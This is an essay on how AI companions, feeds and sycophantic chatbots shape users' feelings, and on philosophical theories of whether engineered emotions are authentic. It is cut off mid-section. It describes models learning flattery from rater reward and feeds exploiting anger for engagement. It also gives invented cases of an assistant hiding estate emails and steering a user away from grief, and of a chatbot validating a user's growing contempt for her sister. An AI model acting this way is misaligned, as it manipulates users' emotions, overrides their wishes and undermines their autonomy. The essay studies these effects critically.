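# AI that shapes human desires and emotions, and whether engineered feelings can be authentic

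## What it means to engineer a feeling or a want

Artificial intelligence systems now change what people feel and want. Sometimes a company intends the effect. It sells an AI companion, a chatbot meant to serve as a friend, partner or confidant, and customers keep subscribing because they are fond of it. In other cases nobody planned the effect. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters reward warmth and agreement, as Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) note in *Affective AI Safety*, so the models learn to flatter and agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An *engineered feeling* is an emotion, mood or attachment that someone or some system acted to produce, whether or not the person who has it knew.

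By that definition, most engineered feelings, such as those produced by lullabies or recruiting posters, have nothing to do with computers. People disagree about when it is wrong to change what someone feels or wants, and about whether a feeling produced on purpose can still be *authentic*, meaning truly that person's own. Philosophers who have asked the second question mostly had drugs in mind, such as the antidepressant Prozac, rather than chatbots.

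### Emotion, mood, desire, preference, attachment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear into the appraisal of the bear as dangerous, the pounding heart, the unpleasant feeling, the raised eyelids, the urge to run, and the attention fixed on the bear. Theorists have never agreed on which of these parts makes the state an *emotion*, but they come much closer to agreeing that emotions are about something. The hiker's fear is about the bear. To fear the bear is to take it to be dangerous, and the fear is *fitting* if the bear is dangerous. Similarly, to be angry at an act is to take it as a slight, and to be sad about an event is to take it as a loss. This is why a man can justify his anger by pointing to the contempt in his colleague's voice, but can't justify a sensation such as the taste of chocolate.

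A *mood* has no obvious object. Someone can wake up irritable without being irritated with anybody. Some philosophers conclude that moods are about nothing, though it then becomes hard to explain how a mood could be appropriate or inappropriate. Peter Goldie held that moods take the whole world as their object. The dispute has practical consequences because much of what a sedative or a soothing playlist produces is mood, and if moods are about nothing, there is no point in asking whether the calm suits the facts.

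A *desire* is a want, such as a thirsty walker's for a glass of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "she prefers X to Y". A patient can prefer the dentist on Tuesday to the dentist on Thursday and want neither. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no mention of mental states. Economists mostly declined to go that far, but a video feed that ranks items by clicks uses something close to Samuelson's notion. Its records show that a user picked the short clip over the long film, but not whether she felt any desire for it. A *preference shift*, a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system serving her, may therefore be well under way before she feels anything she would call a new desire.

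*Attachment* has the strictest definition of these terms. According to *On Being Attached* (Wonderly 2016), an attached person has a lasting desire to engage with one particular thing that nothing else can replace, and feels more secure with it and less secure when separated from it. Security here means, roughly, confidence in one's own well-being and ability to cope. For example, a toddler called Blake will not start preschool without his red blanket, and he rejects a nearly identical one that his mother offers him.

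A person can be attached to something without caring about it. Blake does not mind if the blanket is filthy and torn, so long as it comforts him. Wonderly's darker example is Olivia, a grocery worker who sabotages a colleague's college application because she needs him nearby. She is attached to him but does not care about him at all. A person can also care without being attached, like a man who wishes his distant sister well and would worry if she fell ill, but lives happily without seeing her.

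Two features of Wonderly's account bear on chatbots. First, people can be attached to things that aren't people or even alive, such as a blanket or the activity of running. Second, the need involved in attachment is a *felt* need, which can be mistaken, as when people stay attached to spouses who abuse them. We can therefore infer very little from someone's attachment to a thing about whether it is good for her.

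### Content, relationship, and direct action on the brain

Content can produce a feeling or remove one. A film, for example, can make an audience cry. People also use content on themselves. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* retells an example from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which someone believes he ought to feel more sympathy for the global poor, can't summon it, and sets up his television to stir it. Douglas argues that we already allow this sort of thing. A recommendation feed also works through content, but the system selects the content for the viewer. Ifländer and colleagues describe how such systems assign users to statistical groups that the users cannot inspect, then choose what each group gets, usually to maximise engagement. Emotions make this easy. An angry reader pays attention to whatever confirms her anger, so she lingers on the next infuriating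 item, and showing her another helps the system hold her attention.

A relationship differs from content because the other party responds. An AI companion adjusts each reply to the user's apparent state, and if it has a memory, it can bring up troubles she mentioned last month. Ifländer and colleagues argue that this loop distinguishes conversational systems from feeds. Its effects build up over weeks, so a reviewer who checked each message separately might find nothing to object to. They worry most that a person's emotional responses will drift away from what she has valued in the past, while the new responses feel natural to her. Because emotions also govern what she notices, she would have trouble noticing what she had stopped caring about. Their argument rests mostly on what emotions do, and it would be hard to test because the people affected could not simply report the change.

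*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who call an influence *indirect* if it arrives through the senses and passes through the person's psychology, as all conversation does. A *direct* influence bypasses perception and works as a physical or electrochemical reaction in the brain, as drugs, electrodes and magnetic pulses do.

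Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe "Mr. B.", a patient in Amsterdam who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. His disorder went from extremely severe to mild. About six months after surgery, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, dropping the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and the Dutch songs he had listened to for decades. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites and ignored Cash without realising it.

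This is one patient, and his doctors consider several explanations. One is that he had become more confident (he had begun to call himself "Mr. B. II") and found music to match. His taste for the music came and went with the current, which links the two, though the current may have acted by making him more confident. The electrodes held no information about country music, so he still had to hear the song on the radio.

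Direct action on the brain is still mostly medical. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a human trial of an implant for depression that has resisted other treatment. Popular Science's *A brain implant to treat depression gets FDA greenlight to start trials* reports that researchers will follow about ten participants for a year. Stimulation through the scalp is further along. HealthDay's *Temporal Interference Stimulation Targeting Prefrontal Cortex May Alleviate Depression Symptoms* (2026) summarises a randomized trial of 69 people with mild depressive symptoms, in which three daily sessions eased the symptoms. In healthy adults the same stimulation improved reward learning, a step towards changing wants as well as moods, because reward learning is the process by which people come to pursue what has been rewarding before.

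So far, AI systems influence people's feelings almost entirely through content and relationships. The small but growing exception is direct stimulation of the brain. Kallioniemi's *Minds that can meet the future* describes magnetic stimulation systems that read a patient's brain activity and time each pulse to it, which advances in AI have helped make possible. Fox News' *China's ultrasound brain tech race heats up*, which covers companies developing ultrasound devices for the brain, mentions that OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a startup that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded.

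The philosophical debate developed around the medical cases. *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity* states the standard question: given a person S, an emotion E and an enhancement X, when does S's use of X undermine the authenticity of E? X could be a video feed or an AI companion as well as a pill, but it is less certain that the answers developed for drugs also apply to AI.

A chatbot doesn't necessarily leave people more control over their feelings than a drug does. People are generally thought to have most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about what they see and hear. But a user may read every message and still not notice the gradual effect of thousands of them, while someone who takes an antidepressant usually knows that she has taken it and why. A chatbot can also be adjusted in response to her reactions, unlike a pill. However, words and pictures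 can give people reasons for a feeling, which drugs can't. A documentary about a famine, for example, may sadden a viewer by showing her something sad.

Some philosophers doubt that it matters much, morally, whether a feeling is changed by acting on the brain directly or through the senses. Neil Levy has argued that if the mind extends beyond the skull into notebooks and other tools, it is doubtful that drugs and stimulation differ fundamentally from older ways of changing minds. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* argues against this position. *The Medicalization of Love* raises a similar doubt with a more ordinary example. Couples already raise their levels of oxytocin and dopamine with massages, sex and shared adventures, sometimes openly to feel closer, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the closeness fake.

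### Judging the influence and judging the feeling

Whether it was wrong to make someone feel something is a separate question from whether the feeling is really theirs. The first is about the act, and the answer may depend on deception, on consent, or on whether the act was *manipulation*, influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. People confuse the two questions, usually by assuming that a feeling produced by wrongful means must be inauthentic, but examples show that the answers can differ.

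| | The feeling seems her own or his own | The feeling seems hollow |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody did wrong** | A friend takes a woman to hear a choir, and she comes to love the music. | A man freely takes a pill so as to feel joy at his brother's wedding. He feels a glow that has little to do with his brother. |
| **Somebody did wrong** | Friends trick two people into believing that each secretly loves the other. They fall in love, and stay in love after the lie comes out. | Someone slips a drug into a colleague's drink. The colleague feels a devotion that is gone by morning. |

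Friends play the same trick on Beatrice and Benedick in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, and audiences do not usually think the marriage is a sham. One can think the friends were wrong to lie and still think the love is real. The wedding guest is the reverse case, since he consented to everything and deceived no one.

A theorist could still classify the examples differently. If a feeling's history decides whether it is authentic, the lie may taint Benedick's love, and if the wedding guest's own approval is enough, his glow may be authentic. The table shows only that anyone who infers one verdict from the other needs an argument for doing so. This matters in practice for AI, because a regulator can condemn the way a company cultivated its users' affection without telling those users that they never felt any.

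### Mara, Tomas and Ines

Three invented cases are harder to place in the table.

Mara was born in 2004 and longs for 1985. For months she has watched AI-made videos of that year, which show children cycling home at dusk and a shopping mall with a fountain, while a soft voice asks whether she remembers. She knows she was not there. The mall never existed. Her longing is strong enough that she has started buying cassettes.

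Tomas lives alone and loves his chatbot, which he knows is a program. He has talked to it every evening for two years, and it remembers his brother's name and the job interview he was dreading. He is attached to it by Wonderly's criteria, because he cannot settle when the service goes down and a different chatbot, even a cleverer one, would be no use to him.

Ines's mother died in the spring. Ines asked the AI assistant that handled her calendar and messages to help her get through the funeral, and it has kept helping since. It holds back emails about the estate, queues quiet music, and changes the subject when she starts to talk about the hospital. By autumn she is sleeping and working well, but she has not cried. The assistant has engineered her emotions by keeping her from feeling grief.

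Whether Mara's longing, Tomas's love and Ines's calm are authentic depends on what "authentic" means. Philosophers have used the word for loyalty to one's essence, self-creation and honest self-presentation, among other things, and *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* says it is unclear how to understand it. Part of the difficulty is a disagreement about whether a person discovers a self that is already there or makes one, two ideas that *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?* contrasts. An offender might volunteer for a brain treatment that will help him feel remorse. His remorse looks suspect if authenticity means being true to the self he already has, but if it means shaping himself, the decision to become someone who feels remorse may be as authentic as anything he has done.

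Four answers have come out of these arguments. The first is that a feeling is a person's own if it arose in the right way from her history and her view of things (*origin*). The second is that it is her own if she approves of it on reflection, wherever it came from (*endorsement*). The third is that an emotion is authentic if it suits its object, as fear suits danger (*fit*). The fourth is that authenticity matters less than whether the person is doing well and consented to the influence.

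## Authenticity as a matter of origin or of endorsement

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, the eldest of ten children in a poor housing project, who suffered abuse and neglect. When she was twelve, her father died and her mother fell into a lasting depression. Tess took charge of her siblings, steered them into steady jobs and marriages, and built a career in business. By the time she came to Kramer, she was depressed and had gone from one abusive partner to the next.

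Imipramine, an older antidepressant, lifted Tess's depression, and she felt like herself again. Kramer then put her on Prozac to prevent a relapse, and she changed far more than he had intended. She became firmer at work, her relationships with men improved, and she moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived before. After nine months she came off the drug and stayed well, but about eight months later she told Kramer that she was slipping. "I'm not myself," she said. She now saw the shy, burdened woman she had been for most of her life as ill.

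The story prompts conflicting intuitions, as Ahlin Marceta (2020) observes in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*. If Tess says that the cheerful, confident woman is who she really is, it is hard to see who could correct her, yet that woman appeared only because of a pill. Those who side with Tess usually appeal to her endorsement of these traits, while those who doubt her usually appeal to the traits' origin.

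### The case for endorsement

Harry Frankfurt gave the endorsement view its best-known form in 1971. A heroin addict may want the drug and also want to be free of wanting it. The second want is a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, which involve wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving so that he can understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

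Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes heroin because of a craving he wishes he didn't have, and which is in a sense foreign to him. His willing addict is equally addicted and would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he is glad to want it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) explains that, for Frankfurt, the willing addict makes the desire his own by identifying with it. Frankfurt later treated feelings in the same way. A man may want to act from warmth and generosity but find himself driven by a harsh envy he disapproves of. On Frankfurt's view, the envy is external to him even though it occurs in his own mind.

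The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out a dilemma that critics have raised about what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it means only that a person admits the desire is part of her, then addicts identify with their cravings and the condition is far too easy to meet. If it means that she approves of the desire, the condition is too hard to meet, because people have plenty of traits that are authentically theirs and that they don't much like. Talbert adds that the envious man probably wasn't overpowered by his envy. It tempted him and he gave in, which is why we would still blame him. So disapproval alone doesn't make a feeling foreign. An endorsement theorist can concede this and still hold that wholehearted approval is enough to make a feeling one's own. Most of the argument about engineered feelings concerns that claim.

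The endorsement view is attractive partly because nobody chooses her first desires. They come from parents, genes and accidents, so if a desire had to come from the self to belong to it, no desire would. Frankfurt avoids this problem by ignoring a desire's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that in strict versions of this approach, all that matters is whether a person is at odds with herself when she acts, regardless of the origin or content of her higher-order attitudes.

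Existentialists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people make themselves through their choices and aren't born with an essence they could be true or false to. The bioethicist David DeGrazia applied this idea of self-creation to Prozac, using the example of Marina, a woman who isn't ill but wants to be more outgoing, confident and decisive. DeGrazia sees no reason why taking a drug should be less authentic than years of therapy if she has thought about what sort of person she wants to be and is honest with herself about what she is doing. In his view, her own values guide the change, and the drug is a tool for making it.

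The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer distinguishes two senses in which an emotion can be artificial. It may have an artificial cause, such as a drug, or it may feel fake. Kraemer argues that the first does not produce the second. If a drug makes Peter feel proud, then what he feels is pride. If he feels something noticeably different, the drug has failed to make him proud. Artificial means therefore need not lead to inauthentic emotions. For Kraemer, an emotion is authentic when the person experiences it as her own and identifies with it, as Tess does.

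Another of Kramer's patients, Philip, responded just as well to Prozac but hated it. The drug made him cheerful, but he thought his bitterness was a legitimate response to a troubled youth. He felt phony without it and was relieved to stop the medicine. Comparing Tess and Philip provides a good argument for endorsement. If a mood's chemical origin settled whether it was authentic, we should judge both cases the same way, but most people would call Philip's cheerfulness alien and at least hesitate to say the same of Tess's. The obvious difference is that she embraced the drug's effects and he didn't.

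### When the approval is engineered too

Philip could at least object, but an intervention might have changed his opinion of his feelings along with the feelings themselves. Alfred Mele gave the standard example of this in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, an equally gifted colleague, has thought carefully about how she wants to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann and brainwashers to install the same values in Beth, without telling either woman.

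Beth now wants to work all day and approves of this desire. Cyr (2019) retells the story in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* with Beth as a student who drops a camping trip to study. The new desire surprises her, but she weighs the reasons for and against it before she acts. By Frankfurt's standard, Beth's enthusiasm is as much her own as Ann's. Mele thinks this can't be right. The two women are now alike in every respect relevant to Frankfurt's standard, so if Ann's love of work is authentic and Beth's isn't, the difference must lie in the past.

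Frankfurt accepted the consequence. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote him as writing that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on where the conditions behind it came from. Talbert defends him with another of Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological double of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then hurts someone out of malice, the victim has every reason to resent her, because the malice is real and is aimed at him.

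Talbert may well be right about blame, but that doesn't settle whether the malice is authentically Beth's. Most of the literature on manipulated agents is about moral responsibility, and one can hold someone responsible for acting on a desire while doubting that the desire is truly hers. According to De Marco and Cyr, John Martin Fischer similarly suggests that people who balk at such cases are noticing the victim's loss of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous.

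Requiring Beth to approve of her approval would not rescue the endorsement view, because the dean's team could have installed that approval too, and so on at each higher level in an infinite regress. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises at the higher levels. This may stop the regress, but it does not resolve Beth's case, because she is decisively committed to the desires the team installed.

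Nobody has done to a real person what the dean did to Beth, though something milder may have happened to Mr. B., the Amsterdam patient who came to love Johnny Cash's music after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* examines a case closer to his. Kelly chooses a brain treatment to make herself more creative, quicker-thinking and more cheerful. It works, but it also changes her personality in ways she didn't foresee and makes her approve of the change. The paper quotes Karsten Witt, who argued that a patient's approval in this position was no more the patient's own than the change was, because the stimulation had produced the approval without any independent deliberation by the patient.

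In reply, the paper compares Kelly with her husband, Larry. He gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and slept eight hours a night. Months later he too was more creative and cheerful, had a personality he hadn't expected, and approved of it because of what the new habits had done to his brain. Hardly anyone would say that Larry's approval isn't his own. He changed more slowly and with more effort, but his new personality didn't come from rational reflection any more than Kelly's did, so if his approval is autonomous, hers is too.

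The comparison counts against Witt's argument, which would condemn far too much. It doesn't help Beth, because Kelly and Larry both set out to change themselves, knew afterwards what had happened, and weren't controlled by anyone else. The paper makes that last condition part of autonomy and accepts that manipulation or coercion could undermine Kelly's approval. But that condition is about history, so an endorsement theorist who adopts it to exclude Beth has given up the claim that the past doesn't matter.

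### Adaptive preferences

People's circumstances can produce the same problem without any brainwashers. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable as the model for what he called *adaptive preferences*, wants that change to match what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he objected that such wants come from a blind causal process working "behind the back" of the person. The fox comes to think badly of the grapes because he can't have them, without ever judging them on their merits, and so he doesn't feel deprived.

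The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who grows up learning that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life, concludes that it is good, and approves of her own submissiveness because it helps her do what others expect of her. Her approval is calm and sincere, but it comes from the same upbringing as the submissiveness, so it gives no independent support. Anyone who says that this competent adult's contentment isn't really hers is claiming to know her mind better than she does, and must explain exactly what is wrong with the way she came by it.

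### The case for origin

On the simplest account, each person has a true self that existed before the intervention, and a feeling is authentic if it expresses that self. Philosophers call this essentialism and often trace it to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. It lies behind much of the unease about Prozac. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, the drug's best-known philosophical critic, said he would find it worrying if a pill altered his personality, even for the better, because the new personality wouldn't be his. Kramer's patients often used the same idea in the drug's favour. According to DRZE's *Controversy about the concept of authenticity*, an overview from a German bioethics centre, many of them felt that the drug had let them be themselves for the first time.

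Essentialists could therefore side with Tess and argue that Prozac gave her back the self she had before the abuse. Ahlin Marceta points out that this assumes something in Tess stayed the same from early childhood, unexpressed, through decades in which she felt and acted otherwise. The alternative is that Tess has confused the person she is with the person she wants to be. But then a sane and well-informed adult can be wrong about who she is, which is a difficulty for anyone who uses endorsement to judge authenticity.

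Other origin theorists judge a feeling by how it arose, without appealing to a hidden self. David Pugmire imagined a drug called Amity. Nick and Rick, colleagues who quarrel constantly, take it and begin to like each other, although neither has changed his mind about what the other is like. Pugmire calls their affection factitious because it came from the drug and not from any appraisal of the other man. If Rick had begun to like Nick after seeing him stay late to help a trainee, the affection would have come from something Rick noticed and valued.

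The US President's Council on Bioethics similarly warned in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that drugs could separate people's feelings from their actions and experiences. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, explained the point in an essay that year, which Ahlin Marceta quotes. Kass wrote that when people improve themselves by practice, they can see how the effort leads to the result. For example, someone who keeps facing what frightens her understands why she is becoming less afraid. In a biomedical intervention, by contrast, Kass wrote that the subject "plays no role at all".

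Kass may be right that something is lost when a person can't follow how she changed, but this can't be what makes feelings inauthentic. Larry understood no more about what folic acid was doing to his mood than Tess did about Prozac. Feelings that come from talking to a chatbot, on the other hand, would easily meet Kass's standard. A user who describes her troubles to a chatbot and feels better after it responds with sympathy can see why the conversation helped. She also took an active part in it, so if something is wrong with the origin of her feelings, it isn't that she played no role.

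John Christman's version of the view relies partly on the person's own judgment. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process by which it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In a later version, she has to imagine reflecting on the desire over time and in varied conditions, with an accurate account of how she came to have it and nothing distorting her reflection. The desire is not her own if she would then feel alienated from it, meaning that she would feel and judge that she couldn't keep it as part of an acceptable story of her life.

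The two versions can give different verdicts. Ahlin Marceta discusses an example in which a mother beats her son whenever he fails to practise the piano. He becomes good at it, discovers that it suits him, and comes to love playing, though he still condemns the beatings. He would certainly have resisted the process, so his love of the piano looks inauthentic on the 1991 version. But he isn't alienated from it, so it is authentic on the later version. The later verdict is more plausible, because he can be angry with his mother for what she did and still love the piano.

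Beth's case is harder. If someone tells the new Beth what the dean did, she may well reply that he did her a favour, since she now cares mainly about philosophy and has never written so much. She would pass Christman's test unless the brainwashing counts as a distortion of her reflection. It presumably does, but to establish that we need to know which influences distort reflection, which is close to the question we began with.

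### Which histories disqualify a feeling

Parents deliberately instill values in children who haven't consented and don't understand what is happening. If that were enough to make a feeling inauthentic, nobody would have any authentic feelings. Garnett (2015) describes the general form of this challenge, which comes from philosophers who think determinism rules out freedom. If people can be free even though natural forces shaped everything about them, he writes, why does it matter "who or what is pulling the strings"?

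Some philosophers answer that it matters when another person is behind the change, because Beth has become an instrument of the dean's will in a way that someone changed by life in general has not. De Marco and Cyr discuss an example against this answer. Sally goes to bed one of the gentlest people alive. Overnight, psychologists replace her values with a killer's, and the next day she murders a neighbour she never liked. Natalie is just as gentle and undergoes the same change, but a freak electromagnetic storm over her house causes it. If Sally's murderous desire isn't her own, it is hard to believe that Natalie's is. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so the manipulator can't be what makes the difference.

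It would also be odd to call feelings shaped by AI inauthentic only when someone planned the influence. Suppose two companion chatbots have the same effect on their users, but one company planned it and the other didn't foresee it when training on people's ratings. The first company may have done something worse, but both groups of users could have the same conversations and end up with the same feelings.

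Other philosophers hold that the problem in Beth's case is that the dean *bypassed* her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. This also explains Natalie's case, since the storm bypassed the same capacities in her. It distinguishes Beth from an ordinary child too, because Beth already had a considered view of how to live, while a three-year-old has none yet and a decent upbringing gives her the means to form one. But the condition as stated covers too much. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences probably bypass us too, and that defenders of this approach don't treat bypassing as enough by itself to excuse anyone. A shop's background music may put a customer in a generous mood without engaging her judgment, yet the mood seems harmless and her own.

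The customer can notice her mood and think again, which is harder for Edgar the Evil, an example from Robert Noggle that Ahlin Marceta also discusses. Edgar's father, a crime boss, uses ordinary child-rearing techniques to encourage his selfishness and violence and to discourage his compassion. Edgar had no earlier, kinder self for this upbringing to bypass. But to see anything wrong with his cruelty, he would need the compassion his father stamped out. The piano pupil's upbringing was also cruel, but it left him able to judge both the piano and his mother. The *Personal Autonomy* entry makes the related point that someone whose indoctrination left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers".

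So a feeling's history seems to disqualify it as authentic in two circumstances. Either the influence that produced the feeling bypassed a judgment the person already had, as happened to Beth and Natalie, or it left the person unable to judge the feeling afterwards, as happened to Edgar and perhaps to the woman who approves of her own submissiveness. We normally take someone's approval as good evidence of where they stand. In both cases, though, we learn little from it, because the influence also produced the approval or removed whatever might have led them to withhold it. On this account, a feeling's history matters because of its effect on endorsement, and a bad history doesn't disqualify a feeling permanently. If Beth learned everything, had years in which she could really have gone back to her old life, and still chose philosophy, it would be hard to deny that the love of work had become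 hers, even though the dean would still have wronged her.

Sudden conversions are a problem for this account. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, observes that people's values sometimes change in ways as inexplicable, uninvited and irrational as Beth's did. New parents and religious converts describe such changes, and we don't usually treat them as impostors. An origin theorist has to say either that a convert's new devotion is doubtful until she has lived with it for a while, or that it connects with something she already cared about. The first answer seems tolerable, since friends of a sudden convert often wait to see whether the devotion lasts.

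Feelings should also be held to a less demanding standard than values. Nobody reasons their way into grief or affection, so a feeling isn't suspect merely because it arose without reasoning. But Amity bypasses Rick's sense of what Nick is like, which would ordinarily lead Rick to warm to him or not.

### Views that combine the two

Several philosophers have tried to combine the approaches. Neil Levy argued in 2011 that we can settle the dispute about drugs without deciding whether authenticity means finding a self or making one. Even if it means being true to a self one already has, a drug could bring someone closer to that self by removing whatever stops her from living as she is. Jonathan Pugh, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, writing about deep brain stimulation, judge changes against the person's values as they have developed over time. On their account, a patient can depart a long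 way from her old temperament and still be authentic if the change fits a coherent set of values that she holds. Erler's *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (2010), which considers drugs that alter memory, offers a true-self account to complement the others, not replace them.

Ahlin Marceta's own proposal concerns when an outsider in a clinic may justifiably judge a patient's wish inauthentic. The outsider needs signs both that the wish departs from the identity the patient has built up over time and that its cause is alien to the patient. Both are matters of degree. In one example, a devoted young ballet dancer refuses minor surgery, although without it she will eventually lose her leg. Her decision is astonishing, but nobody knows of any alien cause, so her doctor isn't entitled to call it inauthentic. Ahlin Marceta deliberately limits the proposal to medical conditions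 that may lead patients to make harmful decisions, and says that it can't settle the case of Tess.

### Affective self-alienation

Ifländer and colleagues coined the term *affective self-alienation* for the worry that an AI system could slowly do to people what the dean did to Beth, so that their feelings reflect the system's shaping but still seem to be their own. They compare it to adaptive preferences, but the fox's wants change because of what he can and can't get, whereas the AI system works on the feelings themselves. There need not be any barrier or shortage that people could later identify as the cause.

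Suppose a woman is irritated with her sister and talks about it most evenings to a chatbot that takes her side. After six months the irritation has become contempt, and on reflection she thinks her sister has earned it. On a strict endorsement view, the contempt is authentic. An origin theorist will want to know how it grew. The chatbot influenced her only through sentences she read and could have disputed, whereas an electrode would have bypassed her mind. But it never challenged her, as a friend might have by asking what the sister would say. Ifländer and colleagues argue that a system which always validates its users disrupts the process by which people check their emotional responses against an outside view. The woman even asks the same chatbot whether her contempt is fair, so the influence that produced the feeling also helps produce her approval of it.

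That makes her case more like Edgar's than Beth's, though much less severe. She still has her judgment, and one conversation with her sister might weaken the contempt. The definition is not evidence that real systems shift feelings this far.

The definition also has a weakness of its own, because it measures a person's present feelings against what she valued before, and people's feelings sometimes ought to move away from their past. Tess's did, and so would those of a man who grew up in a strict sect and stopped feeling ashamed of his doubts after months of talking to a chatbot. Estrangement from the past therefore can't be the problem in itself. The definition has to rely on the idea that the system, not the person, produced the new responses, and that distinction needs something like the conditions that separate the piano pupil from Edgar.

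### Telling people the cause

One can compare the views in practice by telling people how a feeling came about and seeing whether they still endorse it. The woman could reread her six months of conversations and learn that developers had trained the model on ratings that favoured agreement. Her response would mean something different under each view.

| | She still endorses the contempt | She disowns it |
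|---|---|---|
| **Strict endorsement (Frankfurt)** | It is hers, as it was before she knew. | It was hers until she changed her mind. |
| **Endorsement with knowledge of the history (Christman's later version)** | It is hers, provided nothing distorts her reflection. | It was never fully hers, because she would always have disowned it on learning the cause. |
| **Strict origin** | It is not hers, whatever she thinks of it. | It was never hers. |

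If most people disowned AI-engineered feelings once they knew the cause, Frankfurt's followers would have to say that many authentic feelings had suddenly stopped being authentic, which seems a worse description than Christman's. If most people kept them, as Beatrice and Benedick keep their love after learning of the trick, defenders of the strict origin view would have to call those feelings inauthentic against the judgment of many well-informed adults.

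Beth's gratitude to the dean shows that a person's judgment of a feeling may come from the same influence as the feeling itself. What people report at the time is therefore not enough, but researchers could also ask them later, when the influence has stopped. Kramer's patient Philip rejected his cheerfulness while Prozac was still producing it, so the drug evidently hadn't made him approve of it. Mr. B.'s devotion to Johnny Cash lapsed whenever his stimulators ran down, which suggests that it depended on the current. Months after her last dose, when her old shyness had returned, Kramer's patient Tess still said that the woman on Prozac was the real one. This is stronger evidence than anything she could have said while taking the drug. It isn't conclusive, because during nine months on Prozac she had discovered a life she hadn't known she could have, and she was judging her old self by comparison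 with it. But people who have never taken a drug also judge their lives by what they have experienced, and we don't usually think this makes the judgment any less theirs.

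## Authenticity as a fitting response

Some philosophers judge a feeling's authenticity by whether it fits what it is about, rather than by how the person came to have it or whether she endorses it. If a woman is glad that her brother has recovered from pneumonia, and he has, her gladness is fitting. On this view, it is therefore authentic, whether it came from a phone call, a glass of wine or a pill.

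*Authentic Affect* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, responds to the writer Ben Casnocha's worry that someone whose mood improves on medication must wonder whether she is really happy or the drug is tricking her. The blogger, Richard, thinks this question is confused, since anyone who feels happy is happy, but he thinks she can sensibly ask whether her situation warrants the feeling. She should worry if she feels chirpy at a funeral, but not if she is enjoying an evening with good friends, whatever she has taken. Richard adds that when he has felt slightly depressed without taking any drugs, the gloom seemed alien because it didn't match his own judgment of how things were.

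### Fitting, useful and good

An emotion presents its object as being a certain way, and it is fitting if the object really is that way. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something good that one lacks. If a friend wins the fellowship you applied for, your envy is fitting, though you might still think it shabby. In Yao's restatement, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that whether an emotion is morally proper is a separate question from whether it is accurate. A philosopher who concludes that an emotion is inaccurate because it would be wrong to feel it may be committing what they called the moralistic fallacy.

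A review of the pair's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke. If the joke is funny, amusement is fitting, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Good character doesn't settle what is fitting either, because a virtuous person might not laugh at a joke that really is funny.

Fit also differs from usefulness. A climber on a crumbling ledge would be better off calm, but fear is the fitting response because the ledge is dangerous. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, argues that fittingness belongs to its own family of concepts, separate from good and bad and from what we must or may do. People who engineer feelings usually aim for usefulness. A sedative, for example, makes a frightened patient easier to operate on without making the operation any safer.

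Strength matters as well. Annoyance fits a late bus, and fury doesn't.

### Wasserman and Liao's four conditions

Wasserman and Liao (2008), in *Issues in the Pharmacological Induction of Emotions*, apply similar ideas to drugs. They judge each emotion separately, so they don't need to settle whether people discover or create a true self. They conclude that drug-induced emotions can be authentic and no less our own than other emotions.

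Wasserman and Liao reject the intuitive requirement that authentic feelings arise spontaneously, because it would exclude too many feelings. Suppose a woman argues with her husband, then reminds herself how patient he was with her mother, and her affection for him returns. She revived it deliberately, but people wouldn't call it fake. The requirement would also exclude the calm people reach by meditating.

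They propose four other conditions. *Responsiveness* means the emotion typically changes with the facts. A man is hurt because he thinks a friend insulted him at dinner. When he learns the remark was about somebody else, the hurt fades. If a drug had kept him hurt regardless, his hurt would be inauthentic.

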